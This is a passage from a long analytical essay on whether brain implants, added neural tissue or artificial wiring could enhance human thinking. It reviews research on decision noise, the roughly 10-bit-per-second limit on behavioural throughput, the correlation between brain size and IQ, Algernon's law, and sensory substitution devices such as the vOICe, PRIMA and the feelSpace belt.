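Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest a few possible explanations. The running total might drift during the seconds that the brain has to hold it. A slow central stage might not have time to process one card properly before the next arrives. Or the brain might estimate probabilities from too few random samples. Extra computing would help most directly with sampling, because 100 times as many samples would reduce the random error to a tenth. Correcting a drifting total would require better memory instead. Experimenters could separate some of these explanations by showing the cards faster, which should make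 choices less variable if the total drifts and more variable if the central stage is too slow.

Beck and colleagues emphasise a different cause of error, which is combining information poorly. They imagine a politician who gets approval ratings from two polling companies every week. One company polls 900 people and the other polls 100, but the politician doesn't know this and takes a simple average. If true approval stays at 60%, the average will typically be off by about 2.6 percentage points. Weighting the polls by their size would reduce that to about 1.5 points, and even ignoring the smaller poll would be better than taking a simple average. A faster computer would not reduce the error if it still used the simple average.

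Beck and colleagues simulated a network of neurons that located an object by combining sight and sound. Each neuron fired somewhat randomly, but this noise averaged out as the network grew, and a network that weighted the two senses correctly came close to the best possible accuracy. A network that gave too much weight to the less reliable sense never came that close, however many neurons they added.

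Beck and colleagues expected wrong calculations to matter far more than noise, but Drugowitsch and colleagues found that noise accounted for most of the shortfall in the card game. Beck and colleagues had complex tasks in mind, where severe approximations are unavoidable, and the card game is simple. Their argument also assumes that each neuron's noise is independent, so that it averages out. Drugowitsch and colleagues measured how precisely people reasoned, so the noise they found had survived any averaging in the brain.

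The two causes may also reinforce each other. If memory blurs older evidence, a bias towards recent cards could be a reasonable adjustment to imprecise reasoning. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, a theoretical paper from 2021, derives both biases and random variability from a trade-off between accuracy and the effort of computing probabilities. On that account, making the computation less demanding could reduce both. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, that people allow for noise in what they see but not for the noise that their own later processing adds, which would leave them too sure of their conclusions.

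Some problems need more computing power than could realistically be supplied. Beck and colleagues give smell as an example. Mammals have about 1,000 types of smell receptor and can recognise tens of thousands of odours, and the time needed to work out exactly which odours are present grows exponentially with the number of candidates. If each extra candidate doubles the work, 1,000 times as much computing power lets a brain consider only ten more odours, so a better approximation would help far more than extra computing power.

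In the card game, a camera and a small program would beat every participant, so no implant would be needed. Direct integration could have an advantage only where the evidence is already in someone's head and hard to put into words, as when a doctor must weigh a dozen faint impressions of a patient.

### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour is slow, whatever goes on inside the brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that its information throughput is about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, and Meister told The Transmitter that there are on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters a typist might produce in the next second.

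The estimate for typing starts from an expert who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, each would carry 4.7 bits, and the typist would produce 47 bits per second. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

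Expert typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key because it doesn't affect the text.

People take in information slowly even when they hardly need to move, so their fingers aren't the main obstacle. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. A champion at memorising packs of cards managed 17.7 bits per second. Yet each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, which adds up to 1.6 billion. The senses take in something like 100 million times as much information as shows up in behaviour.

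Elon Musk has said that his implant company, Neuralink, is meant to give people a faster link to AI, because communicating through fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. They think people overestimate how much is going on in their minds because a person could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, and this feels like being able to do all of them at once.

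They make a similar argument about input. A blind person needs only the few bits that matter at the moment, such as who is in the room and where the chairs are, not the billion that reach a healthy eye. A computer can read out this information. As with the weather maps, though, this works only if a programmer can predict what the user will need to know.

Their figure is for an expert typist, so it leaves more room for faster interfaces than the remark about telephones suggests. By the same calculation, someone who types 40 words a minute produces about 3.3 bits per second and could triple their output before reaching the limit. Measured rates also vary by task, from about 5 bits per second for pressing the right key when a lamp lights up to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. This tenfold range hardly affects a puzzle about a factor of 100 million, but it would matter a great deal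 to someone buying an interface.

*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025) reported that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that the estimate left out unconscious processes such as walking, which could have much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second.

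That number is almost certainly too high, for the same reason that 47 bits per second is too high for typing. A knee that is nearly straight will still be nearly straight a tenth of a second later, and when someone walks, the position of one leg largely predicts the position of the other. Sauerbrei's objection does not depend on the exact figure, but it mostly concerns balance and movement, so it gives little support to the idea that deliberate thought is held back by slow output.

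Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that all of these measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies. They can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain, and how fast such a stream might be "remains an empirical question". Jiang nevertheless expects diminishing returns from faster interfaces, because an interface could carry out one decision faster without making the next one come sooner. For example, turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes a single decision, and trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the details.

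Jiang also points to brain rhythms, the regular waves of electrical activity that help coordinate neurons. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, but their rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that the brain's timing is matched to that of the muscles, whose basic proteins are much the same in all mammals. If so, thinking much faster than the body can act would take a brain outside the conditions it evolved for. This is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how quickly a person can form an intention.

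### Slow output and good answers

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it." Even if he is right, a limit on the speed of thought doesn't necessarily limit its quality.

Throughput measures how many alternatives someone's behaviour selects among, but not how much work goes into the selection. Choosing one of 30 legal chess moves takes 4.9 bits, so a grandmaster and a beginner who each think for three minutes both produce about 0.03 bits per second, even though the grandmaster wins. A chess program with 1,000 times as much computing power still outputs one move at a time, but its moves are better. Likewise, the number 4,042 takes 12 bits to write down, whether the person worked it out in a second or a minute.

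Zheng and Meister give an example of how much computation it can take to extract a few bits. AlexNet, an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses 650,000 artificial neurons to extract about 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits. A different network could output just as few bits and get most of the categories wrong.

The limit does weaken one premise of the case for direct integration, that much more of a computer's results could enter a person's thinking. Zheng and Meister distinguish a fast "outer brain", which handles the senses and muscles, from a slow "inner brain", which makes decisions. An implant might deliver a million values to the outer brain, but if they are right, only about ten bits per second would reach deliberate thought. That could still be enough, since picking out one faulty cell among the 10,000 in a weather model takes 13.3 bits,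 or about 1.3 seconds at that rate. The million values would be useful if the outer brain could learn to turn them into those 13 bits, which makes perception a more promising place to attach a device than deliberate reasoning.

The inner brain seems to follow only one line of thought at a time. When people face two competing tasks, the second has to wait, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister doubt that a shortage of hardware causes this limit, so extra computing power might not remove it. A realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. The human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, has enough neurons for about 5,000 fruit flies, each of which can navigate, fight and court a mate. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of which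 resource is in short supply.

They suggest that the neurons might be busy switching between the thousands of small tasks that fill a day, in which case they would be less idle than they look. Or the restriction might be inherited from early animals, whose brains had to steer one body through one place at a time. More processors would not then remove the restriction, and by Amdahl's law it would limit the speed of everything that depended on it.

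A device could get around the restriction by examining all 30 chess moves at once and suggesting one, but a screen could show that suggestion just as well. To offer more than a screen, an implant would have to help during the player's own search, for example by detecting which move the player is about to overlook.

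## Does more neural tissue make for better perception and thought?

Natural differences in how much neural tissue people have are the nearest thing to a test of adding computing power to a mind. Sotala argues that extra parallel computing might make any mind more intelligent, because brain size correlates with intelligence in rats, in humans and across species, and a larger brain can do more work in parallel. He expects the benefit to resemble a bigger working memory more than faster thinking, with more trains of thought running at once and more considerations entering each decision.

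### Brain size and test scores

In 1991, the first study to measure living brains with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ in 20 men. A correlation of 0 means two quantities are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they rise together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so brain volume would account for about a quarter of the variation in these men's scores. Larger studies have found that it accounts for much less.

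In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people. In healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Correcting for samples that covered an unusually narrow range of scores raised the correlation to 0.29, or about 8% of the variation. They also repeated the analysis in 432 defensible ways, varying which studies they included and how they combined them, and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37.

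They regard their estimate, a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, as an upper limit because researchers publish strong correlations more readily than weak ones. But poor intelligence tests bias the estimate downward. The correlation was 0.31 for tests that measured general intelligence well and 0.19 for cruder ones. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.24 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score 3.6 points higher on average.

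Men and tall people tend to have larger brains, so a link between brain size and test scores might partly reflect sex or height. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, allowed for both, as well as age, social position and ancestry, in 13,608 British adults. They committed to their analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick the most flattering result. The correlation between brain size and test scores was 0.19, even though their main test consisted of 13 questions in two minutes.

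### Is the extra tissue responsible?

A prosperous childhood could produce both a larger brain and a higher intelligence test score. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, therefore compared siblings, who mostly share a childhood, and found that the one with the larger brain also tends to score higher. After correction for measurement error, the correlation within families was 0.18 for brain volume in a sample of 1,022 people and 0.19 for head circumference in another of 2,698. Correlations of this size correspond to between 3% and 4% of the variation in scores. Earlier sibling studies had found no such correlation, but they had fewer than 100 participants, too few to reliably detect a correlation of 0.18.

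The sibling comparison also addresses the possibility that intelligent people tend to have children with large-brained people. This would put genes for the two traits in the same families even if neither trait affected the other. But each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a sibling who inherited genes for a larger brain would be no more likely than the others to inherit the genes for intelligence.

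In a review, Lee and Morris (2025) explain how genetics provides a further check. If brain size affects intelligence, a genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise test scores. But a variant could raise test scores without enlarging the brain, for example by altering how synapses change with experience. In the data they describe, all 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to intelligence, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction. If intelligence enlarged the brain instead, the variants linked to intelligence should have shown the more consistent effect.

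Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but add that the pattern weakens when larger studies supply more variants. They suggest that overall volume stands in for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. Pietschnig and colleagues think the total number of neurons is unlikely to explain why people differ in intelligence. The two views are compatible if most of the brain's neurons matter little to a test score and some matter a good deal. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, point to one candidate region, part of the prefrontal cortex. In 11,289 people, it was the region most strongly linked to intelligence, and their genetic analysis suggested that a larger surface there raises intelligence.

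The amount of cortex also seems to matter more than its thickness. *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations*, which combined several cohorts, reports that general cognitive ability has an association of 0.154 with the cortex's surface area and 0.073 with its average thickness. In *Intelligence and cortical morphometry*, Lewis, Imani and Tohka (2024) found that adding thickness to brain volume did not reliably improve predictions of IQ.

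Adding tissue could have a large effect even though brain size explains only 6% of the variation between people, because people's brains are all fairly similar in size. *Covariation in the surface area of human primary visual cortex*, by Himmelberg, Kwak and colleagues, reports that the surface area of the cortex has a standard deviation of only about 6% of its average. So 6% more cortex goes with about 2.3 more IQ points (0.154 × 15). If that relationship were causal and stayed linear, doubling the cortex would add nearly 40 points.

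The 40-point estimate is not credible. A doubled cortex would be about 17 standard deviations above the average, no human has ever had one, and the benefits could level off or reverse well before the cortex reached that size. But the calculation does show that a weak correlation among ordinary people can't rule out a large effect from adding much more cortex.

### More visual cortex, finer vision

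The primary visual cortex is a better region to study, because its size varies more and its function is better understood. It is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and it contains a map of the visual field. Himmelberg, Kwak and colleagues report that its surface area varies two- to threefold among healthy adults.

The primary visual cortex gives far more tissue to the centre of gaze, where people see fine detail, than to an equally large patch at the edge of the visual field. Cortical magnification is the amount of cortex given to each degree of the visual field. In *Cortical Magnification within Human Primary Visual Cortex Correlates with Acuity Thresholds*, Duncan and Boynton (2003) measured it with brain scans and found that it matched the finest detail the same people could make out. Since neurons are packed at roughly the same density throughout this area,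 they reasoned that the smallest distance a person can resolve takes up about the same number of neurons wherever it falls in the visual field.

If that held between people as well, adding visual cortex would bring diminishing returns. Halving the smallest visible gap would take four times the cortex, because four of the new patches fit in the space of an old one. Someone with three times as much primary visual cortex as another person would see detail only about 1.7 times as fine, and only if their eyes could resolve it.

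*Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity* (Himmelberg, Winawer and Carrasco, 2022) found that people with a larger primary visual cortex were better at detecting faint patterns. Participants were also more sensitive to patterns to the left and right of the point they were looking at than to patterns above and below it, and more of the cortex's surface processes the left and right.

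*Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance* reports, using scans of 163 people, that the unevenness around the visual field is greater in the cortex than in the retina. The cortex therefore does more than copy its input from the eye. If it only copied, extra cortex might simply reflect a retina that sends more signals, and the retina would explain the better perception. More cortex may therefore bring people closer to the ideal observer, but the link is a correlation, and no one in these studies received extra cortex.

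Not every visual skill improves with area. *Variability in visual cortex size reflects tradeoff between local orientation sensitivity* found no relation between the size of visual cortex and how well people told apart two levels of brightness or contrast. This need not contradict Himmelberg, Winawer and Carrasco, because detecting a faint pattern is a different task from judging which of two patterns is stronger. In that study, sensitivity to the orientation of a small detail seemed to trade off against how much the surroundings influence how it looks. The surroundings often help people interpret what they see, so someone with more visual cortex might be better at judging the detail and worse at using its context.

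### Growing up with tissue and adding it later

All these people grew up with the tissue they have. As a larger visual cortex forms, the nerve fibres from the eyes spread out over it, and later areas learn to use its output. By the time someone's eyesight is tested, their brain has had decades to make use of the extra tissue. The evidence is therefore weaker that extra computing would help an adult who has it installed at 40, because an adult's brain is less able to rewire itself than a child's.

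Putting new neurons into an adult brain would be the closest biological equivalent of an implant. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* considers growing more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplanting them. Surgeons and biologists have tried similar procedures on a smaller scale to repair brain damage. There is also some evidence that human brain organoids, small clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells, can integrate into the brains of mice.

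A hundred million neurons is only about 0.1% of the brain's 86 billion. If extra neurons helped only in proportion to their number, as in the rough estimate for cortical area, they would add about a twentieth of an IQ point. To make much difference, a transplant would need to be far larger or go somewhere unusually valuable. Its neurons would also have to form a useful arrangement, and tsvibt notes that nobody knows how to make high-quality neurons in the laboratory. Donor tissue would come with its arrangement intact, but using it would be more gruesome and possibly riskier.

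Even if transplanted cells survive, connect and fire in step with their neighbours, the animal may not learn any faster. If it does, the cause could be chemicals from the new cells that make the old neurons more adaptable, rather than the added computing. To test which is responsible, researchers could give one group of adult animals working neurons, a second group the same cells with their firing blocked, and a third group the operation alone. Added computing would be the most likely explanation if only the first group improved, while equal improvement in the first two groups would point to the chemicals.

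Genetic changes can also either enlarge a brain or alter its existing tissue, and their timing matters. Giving an embryo a gene that makes it grow more cortex tests what happens when a brain develops with more tissue. Editing the same gene in an adult would mostly alter neurons already in place. tsvibt expects adult editing to achieve much less than the same changes made before birth, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active, the periods when children learn certain things most easily are over, and the edits would miss many cells. His optimistic ceiling for adults is a guess of two or three standard deviations of intelligence, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would still be an enormous change. His reasons for expecting less in adults would apply to most attempts to improve a mature brain.

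He also mentions the possibility of restoring a child's capacity for learning without adding neurons, by finding and using the signalling molecules that control brain development. If that worked, it might be most valuable when combined with added tissue or an implant, since either would give the brain something new to learn. He grants that the capacity may be impossible to restore, for instance because the brain has permanently removed the long-range connections it would need.

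### Algernon's law

One objection to adding neural tissue is that evolution would have supplied more of it if it were so useful. This objection applies Algernon's law, named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. In tsvibt's formulation, if human evolution could have made some change to the brain and didn't, then the change doesn't improve reproductive success. Intelligence presumably helps people survive and have children, other things being equal. So any change that makes people more intelligent must either have a hidden drawback or be one that evolution couldn't have made.

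The law is a good reason to doubt claims that a simple drug or a few extra neurons will make people much smarter with no downside. But it doesn't show how large the hidden downside is, or whether anyone today would mind it. A brain uses roughly 400 kilocalories a day, so one that needed a tenth more energy would take another 40. A slice of bread provides more than that, though in a famine the extra need might have killed someone. tsvibt also points out that people may value intelligence for its own sake and accept having fewer descendants to get it.

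Some changes were never available to evolution, because it had no metal, radio or mains electricity and can't redesign an organ from scratch as an engineer can. Natural selection is also too weak to remove every slightly harmful mutation, so a person with unusually few of them might be more intelligent without any drawback. Evolution may even have selected against intelligence above a certain level, perhaps recently, for reasons that no longer apply.

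Evolution couldn't have produced a computer chip, so Algernon's law is a weaker objection to implants than to drugs or extra neurons. But that isn't a reason to expect implants to help. The absence of silicon from the cortex isn't evidence either way. The law also still applies wherever an implant relies on the brain's own abilities. If the brain had to become much more adaptable to use the chip, there may be a good reason why adult brains aren't already that adaptable.

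### Are brains short of wiring?

Extra neurons might help little if a person's existing neurons can't communicate enough. Long-distance signals in the brain travel through white matter, which consists of axons (the fibres that carry signals away from neurons) and a fatty coating that speeds the signals up. White matter takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and about half of a human's. tsvibt infers that long-range communication must be very important to human thinking, because white matter would not otherwise have evolved to use so much space and energy. The skull doesn't have room for every connection that might be useful.

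His proposal, prosthetic connectivity, is to add connections made of something thinner. Surgeons would put recording electrodes in one area of the brain and stimulating electrodes in another, and link them by wire or radio. When a neuron near a recording electrode fired, the device would send the signal to the matching stimulating electrodes, making nearby neurons fire. Because the device would only relay signals, nobody would have to work out what it should compute. tsvibt thinks a major effect would probably take more than a million connections, far more than current implants provide.

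The argument doesn't show that more wiring would help more than more neurons would, a gap tsvibt comes close to pointing out himself when he asks what the trade-off between neurons and axons implies. Evolution should have kept adding wiring until a little more of it was worth no more than the neurons that could have filled the same space. A brain that is half white matter therefore shows only that wiring takes up a lot of space and that a lot of it is worth having.

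The best part of the argument is that more compact wiring would change the balance. If a metal wire carries as much as an axon in a fraction of the space, it makes sense to go further than evolution did. tsvibt believes that wires are far more compact over distances of more than a centimetre or so, but he marks the claim "citation needed". He also wonders whether near-instant transmission would help. A signal takes a few milliseconds to cross between the brain's hemispheres, about as long as a neuron needs to recover between spikes, so distant groups of neurons that exchange many messages might work noticeably faster over a wire. But groups that need to exchange many messages are probably already next to each other.

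Studies of people give the wiring argument only mixed support. Nave and colleagues found that the link between brain volume and intelligence came mainly from grey matter, which contains the bodies of the neurons, and not from white matter. If people were mostly short of long-range connections, those with more white matter ought to have stood out. (Volume is a poor guide to the number of connections, though, because a few thick axons take up as much room as many thin ones.)

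*Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* looked at brain networks instead of volumes. One of its measures, global efficiency, is higher when activity can travel between regions in fewer steps. Neither this nor two other measures of the whole network had a consistent relationship with general intelligence. The study treated regions as connected when their activity rose and fell together, which doesn't always reflect physical wiring. By contrast, *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* found that genes seem to affect intelligence partly through brain connectivity. But in an exploratory analysis that considered all its brain measures at once, most of the remaining links between genes and intelligence ran through surface area.

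### Connecting areas that were never connected

tsvibt has a second idea that doesn't depend on a general shortage of wiring. Two areas might have almost no direct connection because linking them would not have helped anyone's ancestors. Even tens of thousands of artificial connections between them could then make a difference in kind. For example, signals from the prefrontal cortex could go to part of the visual cortex, which is very good at finding patterns, so that a person might perceive patterns in their own thinking. Or the motor cortex, which learns to combine small movements into long sequences, could send signals to the prefrontal cortex and learn to assemble thoughts in the same way.

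Algernon's law is a stronger objection here. Evolution could not produce copper wire, but it could certainly have produced more axons between two brain areas if they had been worth the space. The best reply is that people now want to do things, such as prove theorems, that never affected how many children their ancestors had. This is reasonable for mathematics but less convincing for something as broadly useful as insight into one's own thoughts, which would surely have helped those ancestors too.

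tsvibt raises several other doubts. The visual cortex might find nothing in the prefrontal signals that the rest of the brain doesn't already know, since abstract thinking has access to those neurons by ordinary routes. Brains may start life with more long-range connections than they end up using, in which case an adult who needed another one could recruit a spare. An electrode is also a crude substitute for a synapse. It might only be able to excite neurons and not inhibit them, and it would not carry the feedback that a receiving neuron sometimes sends to the neuron that signalled it, which may be important for learning.

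Someone might already have all the connections they need for a better way of thinking but not have learned it, so a lack of skill could look much like a lack of connections. tsvibt answers that intelligence is partly inherited, so some of the differences between people must lie in the brain's physical structure. That is a good reason to think structure matters, but the inherited differences could be in anything from the number of neurons to the chemistry of their synapses, and a wire would provide neither more neurons nor different synaptic chemistry.

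For safety, he suggests switching on only a few of the new connections at a time, so that any harm shows up while it is still small. This would also make the idea testable. If a person or an animal improved at some task each time another batch was switched on, and got worse when the experimenters switched that batch off, that would mean the brain was using signals it had never received before.

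## Can an adult brain learn to use a new kind of signal?

Blind people have been learning to use unfamiliar signals since the 1960s, mostly through the skin or ears and without surgery. Sensory substitution delivers the information of a missing sense through another sense. In devices that substitute for sight, a camera takes a picture, a processor shrinks it and turns each part into a touch or a sound, and the user practises until these mean something. This is tool use, because the signal arrives through an ordinary sense, but it tests whether an adult brain can learn a code it didn't grow up with, which an implant would also require.

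### Seeing through the skin, the tongue and the ears

In 1969, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita used a converted dental chair, now the classic device of this kind, to send pictures to blind volunteers through their skin. A grid of 400 Teflon tips pressed the image from a tripod-mounted camera into the volunteer's back. According to *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, volunteers learned over days of training to tell horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines apart, and more advanced users could distinguish simple objects and even faces. They did better once they could point the camera themselves. However, *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* notes that the skin on the back couldn't resolve the whole picture and that outdoor scenes easily overloaded the user.

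The BrainPort, a later device on the same principle, uses the tongue instead. A camera on glasses drives a 20-by-20 grid of electrodes, and the user feels the picture as a pattern of tingling. In *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution*, users trained for 15 hours in five sessions within two weeks. An earlier tongue display with 144 points gave its users an acuity of 20/860, so letters had to be 43 times as large as for someone with normal sight. More electrodes should help, but only where the tongue can tell them apart. Based on tests with eight sighted and eight blind people, *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck* attributes the limit on pattern recognition to the tongue itself.

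The vOICe turns pictures into sound and can transmit up to 25,344 pixels. It plays each picture from left to right, so a sound's timing and position between the two ears give the horizontal position. Pitch gives the height and loudness gives the brightness. A white diagonal line that rises to the right becomes a tone that climbs in pitch as it moves from the left ear to the right.

In *'Visual' Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution* (2012), Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi gave nine blind adults an average of 73 hours of training with the vOICe, in weekly two-hour sessions. Eight had been blind from birth and the other from early in life. They then took an optician's test in which the letter E points up, down, left or right and gets progressively smaller. To pass at each size, a participant had to get more than 60% of the directions right, while guessing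 would give 25%. Their acuities ranged from 20/200 to 20/600, and five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness.

Those are remarkable scores for people who had never seen a letter, but the participants were slow. They took about nine seconds over each E, and a choice among four directions carries only 2 bits, so they took in at most about 0.2 bits per second, compared with 10 for Zheng and Meister's expert typist. Nobody had asked them to hurry, so they may have been capable of more. The vOICe sent more than 25,000 pixels, but Striem-Amit and colleagues estimate that the median participant's acuity, 20/360, corresponds to about 4,500 of them, so the rest of the detail reached participants' ears without being reflected in their answers.

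Zooming in with a camera can inflate acuity scores. It makes each letter larger but shows less of the scene, so even a device with few pixels can score well. Striem-Amit and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the field of view at 66 degrees. Outside the formal test, their trainees could copy the posture of someone standing a few metres away and walk down crowded corridors without hitting obstacles.

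Some of this skill does not require months of practice. In *How well do you see what you hear?* (Haigh, Brown and colleagues, 2013), blindfolded sighted people who had never used the vOICe scored well above chance straight away and markedly better when they took the test again. A good encoding can therefore draw on associations people already have, which training can build on. Changing the encoding can also help. *Color improves “visual” acuity via sound* (Levy-Tzedek, Riemer and Amedi, 2014) tested a different device, the EyeMusic, which turns pictures into musical notes and also conveys colour. The 23 participants could identify smaller Es when the letter's long stroke was red and its three short strokes were white.

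### Devices that process the signal first

A cochlear implant's processor has to convey speech through roughly 12 to 22 electrodes. It splits the sound from the microphone into frequency bands, about one for each electrode. For each band, it tracks how the loudness rises and falls, and discards the much faster vibrations of the sound wave. It then compresses the loudness into the narrow range of currents between what the user can barely hear and what would be uncomfortable. This compressed loudness sets the strength of a steady train of electrical pulses. The electrodes deliver their pulses one at a time because simultaneous currents would merge.

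A cochlear implant's electrodes lie along the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, where high notes normally excite the end near the entrance and low notes the far end. In the word "see", the hiss of the *s* mainly drives the electrodes near the entrance, and the vowel activates others further along. The brain has to get used to a coarse version of the ear's own code, which is much easier than learning an arbitrary one.

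The PRIMA implant does something similar for the eye. In late age-related macular degeneration, the cells that detect light die at the centre of the retina, but many of the cells behind them survive. Surgeons slide a chip two millimetres wide under the damaged patch. A camera in a pair of glasses films the scene, a pocket processor adjusts the picture, and the glasses project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. According to *Maximizing the fidelity of a photovoltaic subretinal prosthesis for human patients*, this light is invisible, so it doesn't disturb the healthy retina around the chip. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns the light it receives into current that stimulates nearby surviving cells.

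Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, report on 38 patients with an average age of 79. A year after surgery, the researchers could test 32 of them, and 26 of those could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. The average gain with the glasses was 24.5 letters, enough to read letters about a third as large. In a survey, 27 of the 32 said they used the device at home to read letters, numbers or words.

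Without zoom, patients' average acuity was 20/417, exactly the limit set by the size of the chip's pixels, so their brains apparently used all the detail it delivered. The vOICe users had far more pixels than they could use. This difference makes sense if learning is easier when a signal enters the right pathway in roughly the right format, but it could also be because the patients, unlike the vOICe users, had spent most of their lives seeing.

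An acuity of 20/417 is no better than what the patients could already manage using the healthy edge of the retina. The gain on the eye chart came from processing in the glasses, which could magnify the picture up to 12 times and sharpen its contrast before delivering it. But ordinary magnifiers and implanted telescopes also enlarge the picture, and Holz and colleagues put the typical gain from those devices at about 12 letters. The gain with PRIMA was roughly twice that, and it left the patients' side vision at its normal size. However, the two figures come from different studies, and the PRIMA trial had no control group.

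However, nineteen of the patients had serious complications, 26 in all, such as raised pressure in the eye. Most occurred in the first two months, and most were temporary. A questionnaire about how poor sight affected patients' lives showed no change, although Holz and colleagues point out that the trial was too small to detect one and that the questionnaire may not suit people who see so little. Science Corporation, the company developing the implant, helped fund the trial and analysed the data.

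The patients also seem to have kept improving after the first six months. Six months after surgery, 20 of the 35 people tested had gained ten letters, and at a year 26 of 32 had. Their sight without the glasses didn't change, so the eye itself wasn't recovering. They were probably getting better at interpreting the signal, or at choosing the right zoom and brightness for each task.

### A sense of north

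Restoring a lost sense does not show whether a brain can use one it never had. Sensory augmentation tests this by delivering information that none of the user's natural senses provides. Saskia Nagel and her collaborators in Osnabrück developed the feelSpace belt and first described it in 2005. The belt has a compass and a ring of small motors, and only the motor nearest to north vibrates. When the wearer turns left, the vibration moves round to the right, so the wearer can always feel where north is.

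According to *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition*, people who wore the belt for several weeks gradually stopped noticing the vibration, but the information became part of their sense of direction. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* reports that sighted wearers described a feeling of "never getting lost again". Two blind wearers became better at getting around. In one test, experimenters led blind wearers along a complicated path and asked them to point back to the start. The wearers pointed more accurately with the belt. The result is stronger evidence than the reports of feeling secure, which might be influenced by the wearers' hope that the belt works.

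In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016), König and colleagues trained participants with the belt for seven weeks in their everyday surroundings and looked for changes in the brain. The participants' sleep changed early in the training in a way that fits learning a new skill, and brain scans suggested that the training involved areas for sensation, movement and navigation. The study started from the theory that to perceive is to know how sensations change as one moves, which would explain why users of the dental chair improved once they controlled the camera. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023) tested the belt in virtual reality, with 16 motors signalling an artificial north, and found that wearers learned the layout of their surroundings better.

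A handheld compass would give a belt wearer the same information, but the wearer doesn't have to remember to look at the belt. This bears on the fourth premise of the case for direct integration, that a tool's user has to ask for its results and attend to them. The belt partly avoids both steps without an implant. But it delivers only one number, the direction of north relative to the wearer, which changes only when the wearer turns.

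### Infrared rats

Experiments on animals can send the new signal straight to the cortex. Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013), in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, gave six adult rats a sense of infrared light, which rats can't see. The rats first learned to find water in a round chamber by going to whichever of three ports had a lamp on. The researchers then fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and connected it to electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. The electrodes delivered electrical pulses, which came faster as the infrared light got stronger, up to 400 a second. The rats then did the same task with infrared lamps instead of visible ones.

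At first the rats poked their noses into ports at random, and some scratched their faces when the pulses came, as if something had touched their whiskers. Later they began sweeping their heads from side to side to find the source. They took 26 days on average to reach 70% correct, the standard they had met with visible light, and eventually got 93% right. They also took about a second less to reach the right port than they had at first.

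The controls make other explanations hard to support. When Thomson and colleagues left the infrared lamps on but switched off the stimulation, two trained rats fell from 69% correct to 8%, so the rats weren't seeing the lamps or hearing them hum. The rats also did worse when the pulses came at a constant rate, which indicated only that there was infrared light somewhere in front of them, so they had been using the strength of the signal as well as its presence. The whisker area also kept its original function. Of 76 neurons recorded in two trained rats, 63 still responded to the whiskers, and 52 of those also responded to the stimulation.

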